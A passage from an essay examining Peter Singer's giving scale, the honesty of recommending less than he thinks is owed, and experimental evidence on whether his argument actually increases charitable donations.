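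The post's author then asked her whether the aim was to reach the most people or to raise the most money, which would probably mean asking for larger gifts and focusing on richer donors. She said they try to do both. But Singer recommends less than he thinks people owe because he expects that to raise the most money, so a standard that attracts more donors but less money would not meet his aim.

Singer also says that people who give 5 per cent will probably be no less happy, and may well be happier. He cites a survey of 30,000 American households in which people who gave to charity were 43 per cent more likely to call themselves "very happy", though he admits that surveys can't show whether giving makes people happy or happy people give. He also cites an experiment in which researchers gave $100 to each of 19 women and scanned their brains while they chose whether to pass some of it on to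 a food bank. Giving activated the areas that respond to sweet food and to receiving money. The experiment is weak support for a lifelong standard, because the women were giving away money they had just received.

### What the scale would raise

If everyone in the upper half of American taxpayers followed the scale, they would give $618 billion a year. Americans earn about a third of the combined income of the OECD countries, so Singer multiplies by three to get more than $1.8 trillion for the rich world. He then subtracts $500 billion because many of the other countries have fewer very rich people, which leaves $1.3 trillion. That is 20 times The Economist's estimate of the cost of lifting everyone out of extreme poverty, and about two and a half times the higher estimate of $525 billion that accounts for the difficulty of finding the poor.

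Singer writes that people earning less than $140,000 would give only $48 billion of the $618 billion, and that the top tenth would give $556 billion. These figures don't add up to $618 billion. In the book's appendix, the two lowest brackets give $20.3 billion and $42.6 billion, or about $63 billion from people earning less than $140,000, and the top tenth gives $555 billion. The $48 billion is therefore a mistake, and may have come from another column of the same table, where the average income in the lowest bracket is $48,020.

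Even with this correction, four fifths of the people covered by the scale would supply only a tenth of the money, while the top 1 per cent of taxpayers would supply two thirds. The average taxpayer in the highest bracket would give nearly $63 million a year, as much as 105,000 people earning $60,000. These figures fit awkwardly with the book's emphasis on bottled water and lattes, because the richest people would contribute far more of the total than the readers Singer usually addresses. In an earlier chapter, *What Should a Billionaire Give-and What Should You?*, he proposed a scale for only the top tenth of earners.

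But the middle-class share is small mainly because Singer sets low rates for the middle class. People earning between $40,000 and $140,000 have a combined income of about $4.25 trillion, a tenth of which would be $425 billion. Even $63 billion is almost as much as The Economist's estimate of the cost of ending extreme poverty.

The basic argument still applies to a middle-class reader. According to the figures, the rich could end extreme poverty without her help, but they aren't doing so, and she could excuse herself only by appealing to the fair-share view, which Singer rejects.

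The figures do affect whom he should try to persuade. Alexander suggests that a low standard may be a mistake where a few people matter far more than everyone else, because it could weaken the pressure on them. A billionaire has less reason to give half if giving 10 per cent earns him the same praise as it earns a teacher. Singer's rising rates partly deal with this problem. He explained in 2009 that he included ordinary earners because he wanted giving to the world's poor to become part of the general culture. That may also be the best way to influence the rich, but he offers no evidence that it is.

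### Tithes, pledges and luxuries at double the price

The Jewish tithe, which many Protestants also accept, would be $6,000 a year for someone earning $60,000, ten times what Singer asks. In a 2023 interview, Singer said his scale was closer to what people ought to give than a 10 per cent guideline. That is true only for people earning more than about $502,000, because everyone below that would give less than a tenth.

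If everyone in the upper half of American taxpayers gave a tenth of their income, they would raise nearly $900 billion, compared with $618 billion under Singer's scale. The scale would therefore raise more only if a tithe put off about a third of the people who would have followed the scale, assuming it put off rich and poor equally. In a survey from 2000 that Singer cites, Americans earning less than $20,000 gave 4.6 per cent of their income, which suggests that people on modest incomes can give more than 1 per cent. But the 4.6 per cent covers gifts to all causes, and Americans give more to religious institutions than to anything else.

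Zakat, the Islamic practice of giving one fortieth, applies to wealth instead of income. Someone with $24,000 in savings would give $600, as much as Singer asks of a person earning $60,000. A rule based on wealth better reaches people who live off a fortune. Warren Buffett had $84 billion when Singer revised the book, and one fortieth of that is $2.1 billion a year, regardless of the income he declared.

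Secular pledges vary widely in size. One for the World asks students to promise 1 per cent of what they earn after they graduate, and the Founders Pledge asks company founders for at least 2 per cent of the proceeds when they sell. Billionaires who sign the Giving Pledge promise half their wealth, which leaves them or their heirs with at least $500 million.

Members of Giving What We Can promise at least 10 per cent of their income until they retire, to the organisations that can use it most effectively to improve lives. Giving What We Can's *August News* (2025) announced that 10,000 people had taken the pledge, and that they had given more than $50 million in 2024. Klijnstra, writing for the organisation, reported 1,080 new pledges in 2025 and a target of about 1,500 for 2026, so the total is now probably between 11,000 and 12,000. About 83,000 people would have to give $600 each to match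 that $50 million. Within three weeks of the book's publication, about 1,700 people had promised to follow Singer's first scale.

Several people have told Singer about another method, which they seem to have invented independently. They give away as much as they spend on things they don't need. The Chicago couple who wanted a $1,100 stereo and a $5,500 holiday would have to give $6,600, which is 11 per cent of their income. If they had only $6,600 to spare, they could spend half on themselves and would have to give away the other half. Singer likes this method because it requires little of the poor and of people like Gaetano Cipriano who live simply and reinvest what they earn. But it requires nothing from someone who spends little and saves everything else for herself, and it relies on people to decide honestly what counts as a luxury.

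### Praise and blame

Singer thinks people use praise and blame to influence one another, so public praise and blame should also follow whatever standard has the best results. His example is Bill and Melinda Gates, who had given away $50 billion by 2019 and remained among the richest people in the world. Their foundation's website declares that all lives have equal value, but they lived in a house worth an estimated $127 million, and Bill Gates had paid $30.8 million for a notebook by Leonardo da Vinci. At $5,500 per life, the notebook cost as much as saving 5,600 people. Singer says they obviously don't live by the idea on their website. Still, he would praise them, because they have given far more than most rich people and have set an example to other billionaires.

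A person can therefore deserve praise for giving more than others do while still acting wrongly by the basic argument. Similarly, people often praise a smoker who has cut down from forty cigarettes a day to five without thinking that five is healthy.

Singer is less clear about where blame should begin. He says that praise and blame should follow the standard we publicly advocate, but also that we should blame people only for doing significantly worse than most others in their circumstances. These rules conflict because most people give much less than he advocates. A lawyer on $205,000 who gives 2 per cent to fight extreme poverty falls well short of the public standard, but she probably gives more than most of her colleagues, so she deserves blame under the first rule and praise under the second. The second rule also makes it hard to blame anyone for giving nothing where hardly anybody gives.

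### Whether it is honest

*Singer and the Noble Lie*, on Bet On It, describes a debate between Singer and the economist Bryan Caplan in which Singer argued for giving about 10 per cent of income. Caplan suspects that Singer still believes people owe everything they can spare, but doesn't say so because it would drive listeners away.

Caplan's main evidence is Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer's *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010). The paper defends the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick's view, known as esoteric morality, that some acts are right only if they stay secret, and that it may be best for some people not to know the true morality. De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept, for example, that a surgeon should kill a patient on the operating table and use the organs to save four others, provided nobody will ever find out. They also suggest that advocating a standard of giving as high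 as the one in Singer's 1972 essay may make people cynical about morality, and that promoting something like 10 per cent may achieve more.

In *Peter Singer — Moral Truths and Moral Secrets* (2023), Walker asked Singer whether the 10 per cent guideline was a case of esoteric morality. Singer agreed that it was, provided it does raise more money, and added that he was relying on Walker not to open the programme with this. But he said that if people worked out for themselves that giving 20 or 40 per cent would do more good, he would admit that the guideline was meant for general use and tell them to give more.

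Someone who wanted to keep a secret would hardly behave that way, and Singer is even more open in the book. Chapters 2 and 10 are in the same free download, and he points out the gap between them himself. Sidgwick thought that the doctrine of esoteric morality should itself stay secret, but Singer has plainly ignored this advice.

Cholbi (2020), in *What's Wrong with Esoteric Morality*, distinguishes esoteric theories, which hold that some people ought not to believe the truth about morality, from indirect ones, which let people follow simpler rules without requiring them to be ignorant of the truth. The public standard in the book is indirect, since readers can learn why Singer chose it. A visitor to the pledge page reads only that the amounts are barely noticeable, though she can find Singer's reasons in the book.

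Asking for 5 per cent isn't a lie, because a request is not a claim about how much someone owes. But Singer goes further when he describes people who give 5 per cent as "fulfilling their obligations". His basic argument implies that this is false of nearly all of them. It would be more honest to say that they are doing much more than most people and could still do more.

Bernard Williams called Sidgwick's view "Government House" morality, after the residences of British colonial governors. He imagined officials who teach simple rules to the people they govern but let themselves break those rules. Singer tells Walker that the colonial attitude is objectionable but isn't essential to esoteric morality. The comparison is also a poor fit for Singer's view of giving, because he holds himself to a stricter rule than the one he recommends.

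Cholbi's own objection is that every moral theory distributes benefits and burdens, and that nobody can justify a burden to people without letting them examine the reasons for it. A low standard for giving burdens people in extreme poverty rather than donors, because the poor would receive more if everyone gave what Singer thinks they owe. Singer could openly tell them that he asks for less because asking for more would leave them with less. They could reasonably accept this, but only if it is true. If a higher standard would raise another $100 million a year, his choice would mean about 18,000 fewer lives saved each year, at $5,500 per life.

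### Whether a reader may stop at 5 per cent

Singer recommends giving 5 per cent because of how he predicts the public will respond, and that prediction doesn't show that any particular reader has done enough. Similarly, a doctor might tell all her patients to walk for 20 minutes a day because hardly any of them would walk for an hour. A patient who knows this and would happily walk for an hour has no reason to stop after 20 minutes.

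She may still have a reason of her own to stop. Suppose she earns $60,000 a year and knows that she would give up after five years at 20 per cent, having given $60,000, but could keep giving 5 per cent for 40 years, or $120,000 in all. She would do more good by giving 5 per cent. Singer's point that human nature is no excuse is a good answer to someone who doesn't feel like giving, but not to someone who has tried and failed, because her plan should account for what she will actually do.

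Alexander recommends that each person set the strictest standard she can keep. He kept failing as a vegetarian, so he now eats only fish at home and allows himself meat other than chicken in restaurants, and he eats much less meat than he used to. Applied to donations, this rule would let some people give less than 5 per cent and require others to give far more. But people judge their own limits and benefit from judging them low.

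Readers who reject the basic argument as too demanding also have little reason to give only what the public standard sets. In the example of the Chicago couple, Cullity's limits would free $4,800 a year for giving, and even Miller's would free $2,000, but under Singer's scale the couple would give only $600. At their income, Singer publicly asks for little more than the $525 they would give under the fair-share view, which he rejects.

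Singer suggests that people who accept his argument but can't bring themselves to follow it give significantly more than they do now, see how it feels, and then try to set a new "personal best". He has raised his own giving in much the same way. The New York Times reported in 1999 that he was giving a fifth of his income, twice the share he and his wife had started with. He later reached a third, which was still not enough by his basic argument.

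## Whether the argument leads people to give

Few people who hear Singer's argument go on to raise their giving for fifty years, as he has. In chapter 4 of The Life You Can Save, he tries to explain why people who would save the drowning child don't save children far away when it would take only a modest sum. He doesn't think selfishness is the whole answer, because most rich countries rely on people who donate blood in return for some juice and a cookie.

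Selfishness is part of the answer, though. Singer describes an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Batson and Elizabeth Thompson asked people to divide two tasks between themselves and an absent stranger. One was fairly interesting and brought a reward, and the other was dull and brought none. The psychologists supplied a coin and mentioned that most people thought tossing it was the fairest method. About half the participants ignored the coin, and more than 80 per cent of these took the better task. The rest tossed it in private and ended up with the better task 85 per cent of the time. Afterwards all the participants said that the most moral thing was to toss the coin or give the stranger the better task. So people can agree about what is right and privately do something else, and a reader who accepts the basic argument but keeps her money may be doing the same.

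### Five other reasons

Singer adds five psychological reasons people don't give. One is the identifiable victim effect, people's tendency to do more for a particular person than for people they know of only as statistics. When 18-month-old Jessica McClure fell down a dry well in Texas in 1987, television viewers sent so much money that she reportedly received a million-dollar trust fund. During the two and a half days that rescuers took to reach her, about 67,500 children elsewhere died of avoidable causes related to poverty.

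Distance affects how much people give, whether or not it matters morally. Americans gave $1.54 billion after the tsunami of December 2004, which killed 220,000 people in Asia, and $6.5 billion after Hurricane Katrina, which killed about 1,600 people in the United States. That is $7,000 per death for the tsunami and about $4 million for Katrina. The comparison is crude because the money goes to survivors, but the American survivors also had a much richer government to help them. *Factors impacting effective altruism*, a 2025 study of 1,403 Americans by Chan and Feldman, also found a preference for helping people in one's own country, of about half a standard deviation, which psychologists usually call a medium-sized effect.

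Giving can also seem futile when it would help only a small share of the people in need. In a study Singer cites, people were more willing to send aid that would save 1,500 refugees in a Rwandan camp when they believed 3,000 were at risk than when they believed 10,000 were. The aid would do as much good in both cases. Someone who calls a donation a drop in the ocean makes the same mistake by focusing on the people it won't reach.

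People help less when others could help instead. The psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students fill in questionnaires while a woman behind a curtain seemed to fall off a chair and cry out in pain. Of the students who were alone, 70 per cent offered to help, compared with 7 per cent of those sitting with a stooge who ignored the cries. This is weaker evidence about poverty than Singer suggests, since the stooge's calm gave the students a reason to think that nothing was seriously wrong, whereas donors don't doubt that malaria kills children.

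Singer's remaining reason why people don't give more is their sense of fairness. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split, say, $10 with another, and if the other player rejects the split, neither gets anything. Most players reject offers below 20 per cent, so they are willing to lose money to punish unfairness. Singer imagines a woman who gives up a winter holiday to pay for vitamin A supplements and then hears about her neighbours' scuba diving in Grenada. She may not want to make the same sacrifice again. But unlike the players, she would save money by refusing, which makes it harder to tell whether fairness is her real motive.

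Singer asks you to imagine that two yachts have capsized in a storm and you have time to reach only one. A man whose name and face you know is clinging to one yacht, and five people you know nothing about are inside the other. You may feel drawn to the man, but it is hard to think of a good reason to leave the five to drown.

### Rokia and the replications

The best-known evidence for the identifiable victim effect comes from Small, Loewenstein and Slovic's *Sympathy and callousness* (2006). The researchers paid people at a Pennsylvania university $5 in one-dollar bills to fill in an unrelated survey, then gave them a letter inviting them to donate some of the money to Save the Children. In one experiment, with 159 people, some letters had a picture of a little girl called Rokia and a few lines about her, some had statistics about hunger in Africa, and some had both. People gave an average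 of $2.38 after reading about Rokia and $1.14 after reading the statistics. Adding the statistics to Rokia's story reduced the average gift to $1.43.

In another experiment, half of 121 people first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics. The lesson cut the average gift for Rokia from $2.83 to $1.36. Gifts for the statistical victims hardly changed, averaging $1.17 without the lesson and $1.26 with it. This suggests that asking people to think harder about giving makes them give less. But Small and colleagues suspected that needy foreigners might be an exception, because people often feel little for them at first, so thinking about their situation could raise gifts. Singer more or less tries to do this with his argument.

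The identifiable victim effect has not held up well. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024) repeated the research in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*. Their best estimate was that identifying the victim made no difference, and at most it explained 0.3 per cent of the variation between participants. In *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) repeated a 2005 experiment in which people had given more to one identified victim than to a group. With 2,003 American participants, they did not get the original result either.

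Gilad Feldman, a psychologist in Hong Kong, worked on both replications, so they are not fully independent, but other researchers have found similar results. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll, 2024) reports five studies with 7,996 people, in which identifying the victim changed how people felt but not how much they gave. Västfjäll works at the same research institute as Slovic, one of the original experimenters, so he had no obvious reason to want the effect to fail. An earlier paper, *The elusive power of the individual victim*, compared appeals about one victim with appeals about many and found no difference.

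In the original experiments, only about 30 to 50 people read each version of the letter, and samples that small often exaggerate an effect. A face and a name alone probably do little to increase giving. This removes some of the support for chapter 4, but it also helps Singer, because charities that can't show donors a particular child may not be at much of a disadvantage.

### Testing the argument

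Philosophers have used Singer's argument for decades without checking whether it makes anyone give. In *Engaging Charitable Giving*, Schwitzgebel, McVey and May (2022) compared philosophical arguments with a story about a child whom donations had helped. The story increased donations, but the arguments didn't. Schwitzgebel wondered whether he and his colleagues were just bad at writing arguments, so he and the psychologist Fiery Cushman offered $1,000, half of it for charity, for an argument that worked. Entrants had to avoid stories, named individuals and vivid emotional content.

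Schwitzgebel's *Contest Winner! A Philosophical Argument That Effectively Convinces Research Participants to Donate* (2020) describes a contest to write such an argument, which about 100 people entered. Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried 20 of the arguments on about 2,500 online workers, then tested the best five against a passage from a school physics textbook. Participants had a one in ten chance of winning an extra $10 and decided beforehand how much of it they would give to one of six charities. Those who read the physics passage gave $2.58 on average, while the averages for the five arguments ranged from $3.32 to $3.98.

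Singer and the philosopher Matthew Lindauer wrote the winning entry. They explain that $25 can prevent a person from going blind from trachoma, and ask readers how much they would pay to save their own child's sight. They argue that most people would pay $25,000 if they could, and that a poor child's suffering must matter more than a thousandth as much as their own child's. They conclude that it is "good" to support agencies that treat trachoma, but they never say that it is wrong not to. The contest is therefore evidence that a short argument can increase donations, but it didn't test the book's controversial claim that not giving is wrong. Jesse Blackburn's entry, which comes closer to calling the reader immoral, brought in $3.52, but the differences among the five finalists could easily be due to chance.

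In *Philosophical arguments can boost charitable giving*, Brodie, Nemirow and colleagues then tested 90 of the entries on 8,982 people. The arguments that worked best mentioned children, said exactly what a donation would do, or stressed how much good a small sum could do. Answering objections didn't help, though Singer's book spends several chapters on it. Schwitzgebel's *What types of argument convince people* (2024) gives simple averages for each feature, some of which bear on the reasons in chapter 4. Arguments that answered the worry that giving is futile by saying that something is better than nothing raised an average of $3.56, compared with $3.40 for the rest. Arguments that mentioned how many other people give raised $3.46, compared with $3.41. Both differences are small enough to be chance, and only six or seven arguments had each feature.

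The best of the 90 arguments raised $4.88. Alex Garinther adapted it from an earlier text based on the pond. In it, he argues that distant children matter as much as near ones and that people ignore them because humans evolved in small groups. He also writes that buying one mosquito net for $5 can save a life. At $5,500 per life, that is too low by a factor of about 1,000. Nobody knows how much of the $4.88 depended on this mistake, but the finding that people respond to large benefits at low cost suggests that some of it did.

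Garinther adapted the text from *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior* (2020), by Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues, including Singer and Slovic. The researchers entered American participants in a draw for $100 and asked how much of it they would give to a charity that GiveWell rates highly. Some read the argument first, some saw an appeal with a photograph of one child, some got both, and some got neither. The table shows each average gift as a share of the most a person could give, and includes the other experiments for comparison.

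| Experiment | What people read | Average share given |
|---|---|---|
| Small and colleagues, 159 people, $5 | Statistics | 23% |
| | Rokia | 48% |
| | Rokia and statistics | 29% |
| Contest, second round, 2,161 people, $10 | Physics text | 26% |
| | Each of the five best arguments | 33–40% |
| Lindauer and colleagues, 975 people, $100 | No appeal | 36% |
| | Singer's argument | 42% |
| | One child | 46% |
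| | One child, then the argument | 44% |
| | The argument, then one child | 47% |

The argument did about as well as the child's photograph, and combining the two didn't reduce gifts the way adding statistics had for Rokia. But the evidence that the argument increased giving at all is weak. Lindauer and colleagues used a one-tailed test, which is easier to pass because it looks for a change in only one direction, and the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the argument's effect just includes zero.

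The researchers also asked participants afterwards whether they had a moral responsibility to help children in severe poverty. People who had read the argument agreed about as strongly as people who had read nothing. If the argument increased donations, it seems to have done so without convincing readers of the duty Singer was arguing for. Perhaps it reminded them of something they already believed, or just made them think about poor children for a few minutes longer.

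A more recent study gives the argument somewhat better support. Vieira, Wiegmann and Horvath (2025), in *Altruistic Behavior in Charitable Giving*, ran three preregistered experiments on gifts to a programme that sends cash to poor people. A Singer-style argument raised gifts above those of the control group. The testimony of a single recipient raised them the most. This is compatible with the failed replications, because a person's story offers much more than a name and a photograph.

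Vieira and colleagues also showed some participants the results of an evaluation of the programme, and this also increased donations. People gave about as much, though, when the figures showed little benefit as when they showed a large one. This is awkward for Singer, whose third premise is about effective charities, because donors who respond to the presence of numbers but not their size could as easily give to a charity that achieves almost nothing.

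One way round the problem is to let donors keep supporting the charities they are attached to. Giving Multiplier, as described in *We match donations to the charities of your choice*, invites people to split a gift between their favourite charity and one that experts rate highly. It adds between 9 and 90 per cent to the gift, with a higher rate when more of the gift goes to the highly rated charity.

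### One gift or a lifetime of them

In the contest, participants chose how much to give from money that only one in ten of them would receive. The winning argument raised the average gift by $1.40, an expected cost of 14 cents per person. That is far less than giving 5 per cent of one's income every year, and none of these experiments tested whether the participants gave anything later.

The little evidence about later giving is discouraging. A teacher who commented on Schwitzgebel's 2024 post wrote that several of his students gave to charity after reading Singer's 1972 essay, but that those he followed up with had stopped once the semester was over. He wondered whether they had realised that the argument asks for more than most people can keep up. In reply, Schwitzgebel mentioned a survey of what professors said they gave in 2008. Among those who gave anything, ethicists gave 3.7 per cent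 of their income, other philosophers 2.6 per cent, and professors outside philosophy 3.6 per cent. Ethicists must know Singer's argument better than almost anyone, so if knowing it made a large and lasting difference, they should have given much more than professors outside philosophy, though many ethicists reject the argument.

Students have sometimes reacted to the argument with anger. In Pulled Up Short's *Is it your responsibility to end world poverty?* (2021), the psychologist Scott Seider recalls giving Singer's 1999 article to seniors at a high school in Westwood, an affluent suburb of Boston, where he used to teach. They hated it, and one wrote that Singer was "quite insane and moronic". A philosopher on the same programme said that her business students at Boston College were usually angry too. In The Life You Can Save's *Students vs. Singer*, a community college teacher remembers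 students accusing Singer of trying to make people feel guilty. She had at first handed out the essay without any preparation, which probably contributed to the reaction.

*Overwhelmed and Immobilized* (Seider, 2009) compared affluent young adults who took a course on world hunger and poverty with similar young adults who didn't, and found that support for humanitarian aid fell among those who took it. ASCD's *Social Justice in the Suburbs* describes a school unit on poverty that left most pupils doubting that anyone could do much about it. One called world hunger "something that's uncontrollable". This looks like the sense of futility that Singer describes in chapter 4. But Seider measured opinions, not donations, and a whole course on poverty is very different from a single argument. The clearest gift he describes is his own. The year before, he had asked younger pupils to write essays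 persuading him to support a hunger charity, and he sent a couple of thousand dollars to the winner's choice.

Some people also change their minds slowly, so a ten-minute experiment can miss the argument's effect on them. In *Getting Good*, Levov (2026) describes first hearing the pond story in a talk at a college. He and his friends spent the rest of the afternoon mocking it, and he tried to forget it, but it kept bothering him. In October 2025 he went to an effective altruism conference in New York.

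### Whether giving makes people happier

People might keep giving if they enjoyed it, and Singer tells readers that they probably will. But the household survey and brain scans he cites don't establish this. Money, good health or belonging to a church may make the people surveyed both happier and more generous. The scans cover only a few moments of pleasure, which are a poor guide to how someone feels in the twentieth year of giving away part of her salary.

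Promising donors happiness also seems to be a bad way to raise money. In Schwitzgebel's averages for the 90 arguments, those that appealed to the reader's self-interest, for example by saying that donating feels good, raised $3.22, compared with $3.49 for the others. Such appeals don't always do harm, since one of the contest's five finalists, by Erik Nook, listed good feelings among its reasons and raised $3.86. But Singer's basic argument doesn't depend on the claim that giving makes people happy, and he is probably wise to use it mainly to reassure readers that giving won't make them miserable.

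### Readers, donors and a movement

Outside the laboratory, the best evidence that the argument leads people to give is still the roughly $600,000 in extra donations that Oxfam and UNICEF received after Singer's 1999 article. But even those donations reflect the combined effect of the argument, its publication in a famous newspaper and the phone numbers readers could call.

In *The Lives You Saved* (Project Syndicate, 2019), Singer names two readers whose lives the book changed. One of them, Charlie Bresler, read it at the height of a career in retailing and offered to build up Singer's nonprofit without pay. By 2019 the nonprofit was directing "millions of dollars" to the charities it recommends, a useful amount but tiny compared with the billions that GiveWell has directed. By Singer's account, Bresler was already dissatisfied with his work, so the book may have helped him decide what to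 do next more than it made him want a change.

Singer's other example is Cari Tuna, who set up a foundation with her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. They have funded GiveWell's research, and they do much of their giving through Coefficient Giving, which committed $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026. Nobody knows what they would have done if Tuna had never read Singer. But if the book deserves even 1 per cent of the credit for that commitment, its share is $10 million, or about 900 lives at the cautious estimate of $11,000 per life saved. Experiments on online workers could not detect this kind of effect, where one very rich reader may matter more than all the others together.

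The argument's largest effect is probably the effective altruism movement. Levov reports that most members trace their ideas to the 1972 essay, and that hearing about the pond was a turning point for many young members. Singer wrote in October 2026 that the story helped inspire the Oxford students who founded the movement, which now has tens of thousands of followers and also works on animal welfare and the risks of artificial intelligence.

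The argument is not the only reason these people give. It had been in print for more than 30 years before the movement began, and generations of students read it in that time without starting anything similar. GiveWell's founders started from a practical question about their own donations. Knowing other people who give also matters, since Scott Alexander pledged a tenth of his income only after he met others who had. And the people who join such a movement were probably more generous than average to begin with, so their donations don't show how the argument would affect other people.

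The US government has also attacked the effective altruism movement. In 2026 the Department of War posted on X that its focus was "Americanism, not effective altruism", and a White House memo reportedly accused the movement of "putting shrimp over families". The administration's main complaint is that effective altruists spread fear about artificial intelligence. Singer replied on 20 October that the attacks reveal more about the attackers than about the movement. He contrasted the lives its donors are expected to save with the deaths he blames on the administration's cuts to foreign aid. Citing The Economist, he added that most people familiar with the movement's ideas support it. This is weaker evidence of the movement's appeal than it seems, because people who choose to learn about a movement are more likely than others to sympathise with it.

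Neither the memo nor the post on X gives any reason to doubt that people should pay for bed nets. But the quarrel could reduce giving if Americans come to associate the story of the child in the pond with their political opponents.
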